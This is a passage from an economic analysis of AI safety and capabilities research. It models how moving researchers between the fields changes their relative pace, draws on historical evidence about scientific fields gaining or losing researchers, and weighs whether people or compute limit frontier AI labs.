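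As an illustration, suppose there are 1,000 safety researchers and 20,000 capabilities researchers, with an elasticity of 0.5 in both fields. The headcounts are round numbers from within the ranges above, and the elasticities are placeholders. If 100 people move from capabilities to safety, safety gains 10 percent more researchers and speeds up by about 4.9 percent (1.1^0.5 ≈ 1.049). Capabilities research loses 0.5 percent of its people and slows by about 0.25 percent. The pace of safety relative to capabilities rises by 5.1 percent, and about 95 percent of that increase comes from safety research speeding up.

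| What 100 people do | Pace of safety | Pace of capabilities | Relative pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move from capabilities to safety | +4.9% | −0.25% | +5.1% |
| Join safety from outside AI | +4.9% | no change | +4.9% |
| Leave capabilities research and AI | no change | −0.25% | +0.25% |

A newcomer to safety therefore does nearly as much for the relative pace as an equally productive convert from capabilities. With equal elasticities, the convert's advantage is the size of the safety field divided by the size of the capabilities field, or 5 percent here. It would be 10 percent if capabilities were ten times as large as safety, and about 3 percent if it were thirty times as large. Persuading people to leave capabilities research without joining safety is much less effective. About 1,800 of the 20,000 capabilities researchers would have to leave AI to raise the relative pace as much as 100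 newcomers to safety do.

The result depends much more on the size of the safety field than on the size of the capabilities field. Adding 100 safety researchers speeds the field up by 8.0 percent if it starts with 600, but by only 2.1 percent if it starts with 2,400. If the capabilities field has between 5,000 and 40,000 researchers, rather than the 20,000 assumed here, the slowdown ranges only from 1.0 to 0.13 percent. Better counts of safety researchers would therefore improve this estimate more than better counts of capabilities researchers.

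By the same arithmetic, each new recruit speeds up safety research by a smaller percentage as the field grows. Adding 100 people raises the field's pace by 4.9 percent when it has 1,000 people, but by only 2.5 percent when it has 2,000.

### When converts matter more than newcomers

Converts and newcomers have nearly equal effects only if safety research can use more people. If a_s were zero, because new safety researchers had no computing power or had to wait for results, newcomers would add nothing. Converts would still help by leaving capabilities research, but 100 of them would raise the relative pace by only 0.25 percent. However, a_s has to be very low to reverse the conclusion. At 0.05, a tenth of a_c, about two-thirds of the effect of a move still comes from the safety side. The two sides contribute equally only when a_s falls to a twentieth of a_c, which is also the ratio of safety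 to capabilities researchers.

Converts also matter more when the two groups are of similar size. If each field had 1,000 researchers, 100 converts would raise the relative pace by 10.6 percent, about twice as much as 100 newcomers. The fields as a whole are far from equal in size, but parts of them may be close. If a company with 200 safety researchers and 1,000 capabilities researchers moved 20 people from capabilities to safety without moving any computing power, its safety work would speed up by 4.9 percent and its capabilities work would slow by 1.0 percent. The slowdown would account for about a sixth of the change in relative pace. A company's own ratio matters most for problems that its staff must solve, such as testing an unreleased model. The size of the whole safety field is a better guide for problems that outside researchers can solve and publish.

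Exceptional people need an adjustment to the formula. Suppose each mover was worth q_c average researchers in capabilities and becomes worth q_s average researchers in safety. The change is then

$$\Delta \ln R \approx a_s \frac{q_s m}{L_s} + a_c \frac{q_c m}{L_c}$$

Moving someone who is worth twenty average researchers in either field has twenty times the usual effect through each field, so the safety side still accounts for about 95 percent of the total. That share changes only if the person is more productive in one field than in the other. Moving someone worth twenty average researchers in capabilities but only one in safety would change the relative pace equally through each field, and would have about twice the effect of moving an average researcher.

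Skill matters for ordinary converts too, because their advantage over newcomers is so small. In the example, a convert must be at least 95 percent as productive in safety as a newcomer to match the newcomer's effect on the relative pace. A convert who is 20 percent less productive, perhaps because the subject is unfamiliar, has less effect than the newcomer, even after counting the loss to capabilities research. One who is 20 percent more productive, perhaps because of experience with large models, has about 25 percent more effect, and most of that advantage comes from better safety work.

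## What happened when other fields gained or lost researchers?

The researcher elasticity of 0.5 used above was a placeholder. Economists can't determine the true value from steady growth, but they can learn more from sudden gains and losses, because they can compare the parts of a field that gained or lost people with parts that didn't. The best examples come from mathematics, chemistry and the life sciences.

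### Soviet mathematicians in America

For decades the Soviet authorities largely cut their mathematicians off from the West, and the two communities came to specialise in different subjects. In the 1980s Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 in statistics. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of them emigrated, and 336 settled in the United States. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) studied how these arrivals affected 29,392 mathematicians already working there.

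The few émigrés averaged 27 papers each between 1992 and 2008, compared with 7 for Americans. Their share of papers rose from almost nothing to about 12 percent in the ten most Soviet-style subjects, but stayed below 4 percent in the ten most American ones. Borjas and Doran could therefore compare Americans who had worked on Soviet-style subjects with those who had worked on subjects the Soviets neglected. Almost nobody had expected the Soviet collapse, so neither group had chosen its subjects with the newcomers in mind.

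After 1992, American mathematicians whose work overlapped with the Soviets' published less. The estimates imply that an American whose mix of subjects matched the Soviet mix perfectly would publish 2.2 fewer papers over 17 years than one whose mix was unrelated to it. That is about a third of the average American's output, but hardly anyone was close to a perfect match, so the typical loss was much smaller. The quarter of Americans with the most overlap also wrote nearly 20% fewer papers that ranked in the top 10% by citations. Younger mathematicians suffered most. Many stopped publishing, and others moved to universities that produced far less research.

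The Americans did gain new ideas. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on one problem for 20 years until he found that a Soviet visitor knew the relevant methods. The share of American citations that went to Soviet research roughly tripled. Yet even the heavily exposed Americans who wrote papers with émigrés produced no more highly cited work than before, though they avoided the losses their colleagues suffered.

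Borjas and Doran estimated the effect on total output by projecting each American's earlier publishing record forward and comparing the projection with the papers that appeared.

| Papers a year, 1992–1999 | Projected without the influx | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Americans with the most overlap (top quarter) | 5,062 | 4,015 |
| Americans in the middle half | 3,519 | 3,607 |
| Americans with the least overlap (bottom quarter) | 901 | 1,253 |
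| Soviet émigrés | – | 371 |
| Total | 9,482 | 9,245 |

On these figures the émigrés added nothing to the total, but the projection was 28 percent too low even for the Americans with the least overlap, whom the influx should hardly have affected. Borjas and Doran's second estimate, for 1992 to 2008, allows for changes that affected all mathematicians. It puts the total 284 papers a year above the number expected without the influx. The émigrés published 433 papers a year in that period, so about two-thirds of their output was a net addition, though the margin of error is wide enough that the true share could be anywhere from none to all.

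Even with a precise estimate, we would learn little about λ, because the number of research posts barely changed. Doctorate-granting mathematics departments had 6,008 full-time faculty with doctorates in 1990–91 and 6,147 four years later. At the 82 strongest institutions, the number fell from 3,740 to 3,613. The chair of Harvard's mathematics department and the university's president asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians settle into American mathematics, and all of them refused. Émigrés who found jobs often took ones that Americans would otherwise have held, so the influx changed who did mathematics more than how many people did it.

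Journals were also short of space. Among the ten countries with the most mathematicians, those that took in more émigrés tended to see larger losses. So did countries whose mathematicians published mostly in international journals, where they competed with Soviet authors wherever those authors lived.

### German chemists in America

In April 1933 the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of Jewish civil servants, including university professors. By 1941, 93 of the 535 chemistry professors and lecturers in Germany and Austria had lost their posts, and 26 of the 93 went on to work in the United States. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) used patents to measure what happened to American chemistry.

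Moser and colleagues compared 60 classes of technology in which the émigrés held patents with 106 classes in which only other German chemists did. Excluding the émigrés' own patents, annual patents by American inventors rose from 149 per class before 1933 to 287 afterwards in the émigré classes, and from 218 to 249 in the others. After adjusting for the age of each technology and other differences, they estimate that the arrivals raised American patenting in the émigré classes by 31 percent.

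The émigrés might have picked fields that were about to grow anyway, so Moser and colleagues made a second estimate, using the classes in which the dismissed chemists had patented before 1933 to predict where the émigrés would work. The chemists had chosen those subjects before they had any reason to think about American prospects. This method gives an increase of 71 percent. The results are weaker after an adjustment for trends already under way in each class. Many of the single-year estimates are then no longer statistically significant, though taken together they still differ from zero.

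At least 34 younger German chemists also moved to the United States and patented mostly in the same classes as the professors, so the whole increase should not be credited to the 26 professors alone. Moser and colleagues think the professors' subjects show which subjects a larger, mostly unrecorded group of scientists worked in. Without a count of that group, nobody can turn the 31 percent increase into an elasticity.

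The increase in patents came from inventors new to these fields, not from higher productivity among American inventors already active in them. The number of inventors patenting in a class for the first time was 35 percent higher in the émigré classes, and about three-quarters of the extra entrants had never patented in any of the 166 classes. The 35 percent rise in entrants and the 31 percent rise in patents do not show that λ is close to 1, because an entrant is by definition someone who obtained a patent. The two numbers would rise together whatever λ was.

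Much of the increase came late. The 47 people who shared a patent with an émigré together had 8 patents before 1933 and 568 afterwards, and their output rose most sharply after 1940. For American inventors as a whole, the effect was largest in the 1950s and early 1960s, more than twenty years after the first dismissals.

In both mathematics and chemistry, established researchers did not gain from the newcomers on average. But chemistry had more room for additional work, because a patent office can grant as many patents as inventors earn and chemical companies could hire, while a journal has a limited number of pages. Moser and colleagues also counted Americans who entered the field because of the émigrés, whereas Borjas and Doran's totals cover only the émigrés and people who were publishing before 1990. Borjas and Doran looked at new mathematicians separately and found that students with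 a Soviet adviser published more than others. But only about 3 percent of students had one, and students of Americans who worked on Soviet-style subjects did worse, so the net effect on students also seems to have been negative.

### Losing colleagues and leaders

The dismissals also show what happens to researchers who lose colleagues. *大学学部内での研究者間ピア効果* (Onozuka 2012), a Japanese review of research on the subject, explains that the dismissals make a good natural experiment because the losses were very uneven. German universities lost between 13 and 18 percent of their researchers in 1933 and 1934, but some departments lost more than half, while others at the same university lost none and can serve as a comparison.

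*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares these losses with the damage from bombing in the Second World War. Losing 10 percent of its scientists cut a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely output varies), and the reduction lasted. The same percentage loss of physical capital, such as buildings, cut output by 0.05 standard deviations, but only temporarily. Waldinger also found that the dismissal of star scientists did much more harm. The dismissed scientists were more accomplished than average, so losing 10 percent of a department's ordinary staff would probably cut output by less than 0.2 standard deviations.

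Equipment may matter more now. *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (2021), from the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, studied fires, floods and explosions in laboratories. It found that scientists who lost specialised equipment had a substantial and lasting fall in output.

Waldinger (2012), in *Peer Effects in Science*, found that the scientists who remained in these departments were as productive as before, even after losing outstanding colleagues. The departments' output fell for so long because they hired weaker people afterwards, according to Moser and colleagues' summary of Waldinger's work. However, a 2009 version of the paper found that losing a co-author of average quality reduced a scientist's productivity by about 13 percent in physics and 16.5 percent in chemistry. Doctoral students in mathematics also did worse after their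 departments lost leading professors.

These losses to departments and people were not necessarily losses to a field, since many of the dismissed scientists continued their research abroad. The best evidence of the effect on fields comes from the early deaths of leading life scientists. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) found that co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 percent after such a death and did not recover. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compared the narrow subfields of 452 stars who died while still active with similar subfields whose stars lived. After a star died, collaborators published less in the subfield, but other scientists published about 8 percent more. The extra papers built on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

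Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin found little sign that the stars themselves had used seats on journals or grant committees to keep rivals out. It seems that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge an eminent figure, and that a star's close allies could sometimes keep newcomers away even after the star's death. Losing a leader can therefore harm the people around that leader without slowing the field, and may make the field more open to new approaches.

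### Adding money

Governments add researchers to a field mostly by paying for them. Azoulay, Graff Zivin, Li and Sampat (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting*, studied grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Quirks in how the agency ranks applications sometimes gave one research area more money than another with equally good proposals. An extra $10 million led to 2.7 more patents by drug and biotechnology companies. More money produced more usable research, but grants pay for equipment as well as people, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of adding researchers.

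The speed of an increase matters too. Congress doubled the NIH budget between 1998 and 2003, from about $14 billion to about $27 billion, and then let it stagnate. Universities had expanded in the meantime, and more scientists were applying. The share of applications that won a grant fell from about 30 percent in 2003 to about 20 percent in 2006. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) concluded that the rapid rise and sudden slowdown had caused serious problems in the market for researchers and had done little to make scientific careers more attractive to young people.

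### Do large fields get stuck?

A field might also slow down because researchers can't keep up with its new papers. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) examined citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. Chu and Evans expected overloaded readers to fall back on work they already knew, and new ideas arriving all at once to crowd each other out.

The citation data fit this account. Chu and Evans measured how similar each subject's ranking of its 50 most-cited papers was from one year to the next, on a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The similarity was 0.25 for a subject with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for one with 100,000. They also found that disruptive papers, which later authors tend to cite without citing the older work behind them, made up a much smaller share of the papers in large fields. The pattern is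 different for the number of disruptive papers, which is each share multiplied by the field's number of papers.

| Papers a year in the field | Disruptive papers | Number | Papers in the top 5% for disruption | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 490 | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 2,700 | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 13,000 | 0.6% | 600 |

A field with a hundred times as many papers had about 27 times as many disruptive papers and about seven times as many of the most disruptive ones. By this measure, large fields produce more new directions than small ones, but far fewer per paper. If size alone caused these differences, the number of disruptive papers would grow as the total number of papers raised to the power of about 0.7, and the number of the most disruptive papers as the total raised to about 0.4.

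Size may not be the only cause, and Chu and Evans concede in their supplement that they can't directly rule out an effect of age. A young field may try many approaches until it settles on a productive one, which then attracts more researchers and more papers. The field would grow larger and its citations more concentrated without either change causing the other. Chu and Evans tested this by adjusting for the calendar year and for lasting differences between subjects. After these adjustments, a tenfold increase in papers raised the similarity of the rankings by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. Without them, the rise is about 0.25, so well over half of the apparent effect of size disappears.

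The 2026 conferences counted above accepted about 12,000 papers, of which 999 were safety papers. On its own, AI safety would be among the small fields where new work can still change the rankings. But safety researchers also read and cite machine learning in general, so a safety paper may have to compete for attention in the larger field.

### How much researchers differ

Apart from the stars, this section has so far treated researchers as roughly interchangeable. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (Bertolotti, Myers and Tham, 2025) tries to measure how much scientists differ in what they can do with the same resources. It uses a survey that asked professors at about 150 American universities and colleges how much salary they would give up for more research funding or less administrative work. A professor who expects to achieve a lot with extra money or time should be willing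 to give up more salary for it. The median professor would give up 10 cents of salary for a dollar of research funding.

Bertolotti and colleagues used these answers and a model of how professors divide their time to estimate each person's productivity. In narrow fields, a professor at the 90th percentile produces about 29 times as much from the same funding and time as one at the 10th percentile. They also estimate that scientific output could rise by about 160 percent if the same total resources went to the people who would use them best.

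These numbers depend on what professors believe about themselves and on hypothetical choices, and Bertolotti and colleagues call them plausible upper bounds. If they are right, very productive researchers are valuable but rare. If productivity in a field follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a gap of 29 to 1 means that a researcher at the 90th percentile is worth about 2.3 average researchers, and that about one in 600 is worth twenty. A safety field of 1,000 people would have one or two such researchers. The estimates suggest somewhat more people at the very top than a bell curve would, but recruiters may not be able to recognise them. In an earlier version of the paper, Bertolotti and colleagues report that the gap between the resources a professor has and should have is often large and hard to predict.

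### What carries over to AI safety

No study has followed a field quite like AI safety, and *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* describes the best ways to grow a new field as still unclear. The most useful lesson from mathematics and chemistry is that newcomers add more when there are new places for them to work. AI safety looks more like chemistry, because the number of full-time posts at safety organisations roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, and safety groups can publish their results online without waiting for space in a journal. But if funders paid for a fixed number of posts, training more applicants would mainly change who got them, as in American mathematics. That might improve the quality of the people hired, but it wouldn't make the field larger.

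It would also be unwise to count on newcomers speeding up existing safety researchers, since established researchers gained nothing on average in either field. The benefit has to come from the newcomers' own work and from the people they attract. In chemistry, the people newcomers attracted made a large difference, but this took a decade or more to build up. If AI becomes dangerous within a few years, most of that benefit will come too late, and recruits will matter mainly for their own work. The NIH's experience is a warning for funders who want to expand the field quickly, because young researchers who join during a boom need jobs after it ends.

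Judging by the evidence on losses, a prominent capabilities researcher's departure will probably slow down close collaborators, but other people may take up the subject and approach it differently. The German departments declined for so long because they could not replace the people they lost with equally good ones. A rich AI company may find such replacements more easily.

Much else in these studies does not apply to AI. The Soviet émigrés added about 1.5 percent to the number of active mathematicians in the United States, and even the dismissals removed less than a fifth of German and Austrian academic chemists. Plans to double the safety field involve a far larger change, so Bloom and colleagues' warning that sudden growth leads to more duplication would apply more strongly. The scientists in these studies also worked mostly at universities, long before AI agents could do research. Papers,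 patents and citations are imperfect measures even in established fields, and they would be worse in safety, where progress is harder to judge.

None of the studies measures a researcher elasticity that can be used directly in the formula for relative pace. The closest figures are the estimate that two-thirds of the émigrés' output was a net addition to American mathematics, which has a very wide margin of error, and the exponents of 0.4 and 0.7 implied by the counts of disruptive papers. An elasticity of 0.5 is consistent with all of them. If 100 people joined a safety field of 1,000, its pace would rise by 3.9 percent with an elasticity of 0.4 and by 6.9 percent with an elasticity of 0.7. The increase would be much smaller if the newcomers had to compete with existing researchers for posts and equipment.

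## Is capabilities research limited by people or by computing power?

Computing power probably limits capabilities research at the leading laboratories more than headcount does. Their spending suggests that 10 percent more researchers, sharing the same chips, would speed up the work by 1 to 4 percent, less than the 4.9 percent implied by the placeholder elasticity of 0.5. But the evidence is thin, and the first direct test of how well researchers and chips can replace each other supports two opposite conclusions.

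Capabilities researchers usually have to train models to find out whether an idea works, which requires expensive equipment. To test a new way of filtering training data, for example, a researcher trains one small model on the filtered data and another on the unfiltered data, then repeats the comparison with larger models if the first result looks good. Experimental compute is the computing power used for these tests, as opposed to training the released model or serving customers.

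### Substitutes and complements

Researchers and experimental compute are substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other. A laboratory that is short of chips might have its researchers plan each experiment more carefully and run fewer of them. The two are complements if each is of little use without the other, like taxis and drivers. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is infinite for perfect substitutes and 0 for inputs that work only in fixed proportions. A standard formula covers the whole range:

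$$F = \left(s\,L^{\rho} + (1-s)\,E^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

F is research effort, L is the number of researchers and E is experimental compute, each measured relative to today's level, and s is the weight on researchers.

Suppose a laboratory spends $25 million a year on researchers and $75 million on experimental compute, and that s is 0.25. Some of the researchers then leave, but the laboratory keeps its chips.

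| How researchers and compute combine | Effort after losing 10% of researchers | After losing 50% | After losing 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | −2.5% | −12.5% | −22.5% |
| In between (σ = 1) | −2.6% | −16% | −44% |
| Complements (σ = 0.5) | −2.7% | −20% | −69% |
| Fixed proportions, in balance | −10% | −50% | −90% |
| Fixed proportions, with chips for only 80% of the researchers | no change | −37.5% | −87.5% |

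The value of σ matters a great deal for large losses but hardly at all for a loss of 10 percent, unless σ is very close to zero. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) expect that AI progress would slow dramatically with only a tenth of today's researchers. The last column shows how much the size of that slowdown depends on σ.

If a laboratory needs researchers and chips in fixed proportions, losing researchers slows its work unless it has more of them than its chips can keep busy. Similarly, if every taxi has one driver, losing a tenth of the drivers takes a tenth of the taxis off the road, but if drivers are already waiting for taxis, the first few to quit make no difference. The claim that researchers and chips are complements therefore doesn't by itself show that departures are harmless.

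The table also assumes that the laboratory does not spend the salaries it saves. If 10 percent of the researchers leave and the laboratory spends the $2.5 million saved on 3.3 percent more compute, effort falls by only about 0.2 percent when σ is 1 and 0.4 percent when σ is 0.5. With fixed proportions, effort still falls by 10 percent.

Complementarity also limits what extra researchers can achieve. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson considers a mild case with ρ = −0.2, or σ of about 0.83. An unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers would then speed up AI software progress about 30-fold. That figure fits equal weights on researchers and compute. With a compute weight of 0.75, as in the example above, the maximum speed-up is only about fourfold.

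### Reading the elasticity from what laboratories spend

Cunningham and colleagues describe a way to estimate the elasticity without knowing σ. If the laboratory in the example spends its money as well as it can, its last dollar must add the same amount of research whether spent on researchers or compute. Otherwise, the laboratory could get more research by moving money from one to the other. One percent more researchers costs $0.25 million and 1 percent more compute costs $0.75 million, so the extra compute must add three times as much research. If 1 percent more of both adds 1 percent to research effort, researchers account for 0.25 percent and compute for 0.75 percent. The elasticity of research effort to each input therefore equals that input's share of spending.

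To get from research effort to pace, one multiplies by the duplication exponent λ:

$$a_c = \lambda \times \frac{\text{spending on researchers}}{\text{spending on researchers and experimental compute}}$$

The best figures Cunningham and colleagues could collect are rough. One estimate is that researchers' salaries are about a third of the cost of training models. Another is that OpenAI used only 10 percent of its 2024 research and development compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments. Studies of Chinese companies and of an open research model found similar proportions. The number of AI chips in the world grows about 3.3-fold a year, somewhat faster than laboratory staff, which grows two- to threefold. Running AI agents for research is a third input, but nobody outside the companies knows how much they spend on it.

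Epoch AI compiled a second set of figures from company accounts, covering MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that went public in January 2026, and Anthropic in 2025. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports more recent numbers from Anthropic's filing.

| Company and period | Staff | Compute | Staff as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $48 million | $142 million | 25% |
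| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $72 million | $183 million | 28% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | at most $2.9 billion | $4.1 billion | at most 41% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $1.7 billion | $9.9 billion, including serving customers | 15% |

The last row understates staff's share of research spending, because much of that compute goes to answering customers' requests. In 2025 these requests took about 40 percent of Anthropic's compute spending. If they took the same portion in 2026, staff would make up 22 percent of the remaining total. But all four rows overstate the share by counting salespeople, lawyers and managers as staff. If only half of staff spending goes to researchers, MiniMax's share drops from 25 to 14 percent.

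A share between 15 and 40 percent is therefore reasonable. With λ between 0.5 and 1, a_c lies between roughly 0.1 and 0.4. The middle value used here is about 0.2, from a share of 25 percent and a λ of 0.75.

Douglas and Verstyuk's *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) reaches a much higher figure by applying the same logic to American industry statistics. Payroll takes about 80 percent of the value that research and development organisations add, so the paper gives labour an exponent of 0.8 and computing capital 0.2. The model fits some long-run data well. Computing power has doubled about every two years, which with an exponent of 0.2 implies a doubling every ten years, and this matches the growth in AI papers and patents.

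But most organisations in those statistics do research that needs few chips. Douglas and Verstyuk also find that performance on AI benchmarks has doubled every two and a half to three years, much faster than the number of papers has, and they suggest that AI has been taking a growing share of computing power. Nvidia's revenue rose from 1 percent of American investment in computer equipment in 2001 to 18 percent in 2022. An elasticity of 0.8 may be right for a university group with a handful of chips, but it is hard to reconcile with a company that spends several times as much on chips as on people.

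### Where this method may fail

Managers may divide spending badly between people and chips. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the spending shares would then reflect what a company believes each is worth, which is still informative, but the belief might be wrong.

Companies may also be unable to buy as much compute as they want. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the price of an hour on an AI chip rose around 30 percent in early 2026 because supply was tight. Anthropic bought about half of its third-quarter compute under short-term commitments, which according to its filing cost significantly more than multi-year contracts. If a laboratory would buy more chips at the price it pays but can't get them, an extra chip is worth more to it than that price. Compute's share of spending then understates how important compute is relative to people.

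A shortage of outstanding researchers has the opposite effect. If a company must raise everyone's pay to attract one more researcher, it will stop hiring even though another researcher would add research worth more than their salary. The true elasticity is then higher than the share.

Stock-based pay adds another distortion. It made up about $1.1 billion of Anthropic's $1.7 billion staff bill, and Dina reports that the bill fell from $1.86 billion the quarter before because some option awards had fully vested. Staff's measured share of spending can therefore change without anyone joining or leaving.

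### A direct test with two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from how laboratories respond to prices. Computing power has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. Laboratories should therefore have shifted heavily towards compute if it is a good substitute for researchers, but only slightly if the two are strong complements.

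Whitfill and Wu's data consist of 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 11 of them from DeepMind. Headcounts come from PitchBook, a business database that does not separate researchers from other staff. Pay comes from financial statements where they existed, and otherwise from job postings, news reports and salary websites. The price of compute is the rental price of the chips each company was probably using. The only figure for research compute came from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024. Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year.

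The baseline version of the test, which counts raw computing power, gives a σ of 2.58. This means that when researchers became 1 percent more expensive relative to compute, compute per employee rose by 2.58 percent. If this estimate is right, researchers and compute are strong substitutes, and a laboratory that loses people can make up much of the loss by using more compute.

The alternative version counts experiments near the size of the best current models. A method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers may need bigger experiments as models grow, and the same chips can then run fewer useful ones. Measured this way, experiments have become more expensive, because models have grown faster than chip prices have fallen. The price of experiments rose faster than wages, yet laboratories spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that researchers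 could not replace them. The estimate of σ is −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value if researchers and computing power must be used in fixed proportions.

| Version of the estimate | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
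| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wages to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Calculating chip prices a different way gives an estimate of 0.89. This is below 1, the dividing line between substitutes and complements, although the margin of error includes 1. That change alone removes the evidence for substitution, so Whitfill and Wu are generous in describing their checks as qualitatively similar to the main result.

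The fixed ratio of one-third is a bigger problem. It conflicts with the estimate that OpenAI's experiments used nine times as much compute as its final training runs. An error of the same factor everywhere would not affect σ, but an error that changed over time would. The fixed ratio also means that the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory could run never changes in the data. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make their second estimate "badly wrong".

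Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right. They note that four companies over a few years are a small sample, that most of the variation comes from companies scaling up their training, and that pay and the use of compute may influence each other. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. More than a year after the test, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still describes strong complementarity only as a possibility.

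A laboratory could answer much of this question by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the easier method of asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled.

### Estimates from the history of AI research

Other economists have fitted the knowledge production function to AI. They report the ratio λ/β, which determines a field's long-run gain from extra effort, and call it the return to research effort, r. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI, compared with about 0.3 for the American economy. The uncertainty is large, and the widest of the three 90 percent intervals runs from 0.4 to 2.7.

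Chan and colleagues average these results and get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. A λ of 1.40 would mean that 10 percent more researchers make the field 14 percent faster, which would require researchers to make each other more productive. A more likely explanation for the high λ is that computing power was growing at the same time.

A made-up case shows how large this error can be. Suppose the true elasticities are 0.25 for researchers and 0.75 for compute, and that the number of researchers grows by 50 percent a year while compute grows 3.3-fold. Research effort then grows about 2.7-fold a year. An economist who counted only researchers would attribute all of that growth to them and estimate their elasticity at about 2.5, ten times the true value. Chan and colleagues likewise warn that the growth of compute biases estimates of r upwards.

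Counting researchers is difficult too. Ho and Whitfill counted the different people who had published papers in a subfield. Too narrow a boundary misses people in neighbouring fields whose ideas drove progress, and too wide a boundary includes people who contributed nothing. Either mistake distorts the result if the number of people counted grows at a different rate from the number who contributed. An author count also gives a doctoral student the same weight as the inventor of a major method, and it misses company researchers who no longer publish. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, so they may understate what researchers achieved.

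Cunningham and colleagues avoid author counts by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of all research inputs, weighted by spending. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability. Efficiency and inputs have both roughly tripled each year, which gives an r of about 1. But estimates of yearly efficiency gains in the studies they list range from 1.5-fold to tenfold, which would give an r between 0.4 and 2.1.

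None of these numbers measures the effect of adding researchers alone. If r is 1 and the staff share is 25 percent, adding 10 percent more researchers without more chips would eventually raise algorithmic efficiency by about 2.4 percent.

### Research judgement and the queue for chips

The best argument that people matter is that somebody has to choose the experiments. A laboratory has far more ideas than it has chips to test, and a researcher who can tell in advance which will fail saves the compute they would have used. Good researchers can also learn from small experiments. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and that more research might improve these predictions. They add that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius.

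Researchers' pay also suggests that capabilities research is limited partly by people. In 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered top researchers enormous pay packages, which the company probably would not have done if it thought it needed only chips. But Zuckerberg also promised that the new laboratory would have "industry-leading levels of compute", which suggests that top researchers expect to achieve less without it. High pay may also reflect other benefits, such as taking researchers and their knowledge away from rivals.

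On the other hand, companies would probably not spend so much on chips unless computing power did much to limit the pace of research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025 and that its computing power grew about fourfold a year. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads applied deep learning at the chip maker Nvidia, said of his team that "the cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees", according to R&D World.

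Small experiments may also miss the most important improvements. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when training uses a lot of compute but fairly small ones when it uses little. A researcher with few chips could have tested it and seen little reason to continue. One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that better algorithms raised training efficiency 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale.

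If researchers are waiting for chips, a departure frees up computing time for someone else. The laboratory loses only the difference in value between the departing researcher's experiments and the next-best ones in the queue. That difference is small for a typical researcher in a large group with many good ideas, but large for someone whose ideas are much better than the rest.

These two arguments are compatible. A few people's judgement can be very valuable even if the number of researchers matters little. This seems the most plausible explanation for why laboratories offer fortunes to individual researchers but still spend most of their research money on chips.

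### The effect of one departure

The table shows what each view implies if nobody fills the vacancy and the chips stay where they are.

| View | a_c | One average researcher leaves a laboratory of 1,000 | 100 leave a field of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People set the pace | 0.8 | −0.08% | −0.40% |
| Middle estimate from spending | 0.2 | −0.02% | −0.10% |
| Chips set the pace and researchers are in surplus | 0 | no change | no change |

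An exceptional researcher who earns fifty times the average in a laboratory of 1,000 people accounts for about 5 percent of the payroll. If staff make up a quarter of research spending, and shares of spending reflect shares of research effort, that researcher contributes a little over 1 percent of the laboratory's effort, as much as fifty average colleagues combined. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how well the company has judged the researcher's worth.

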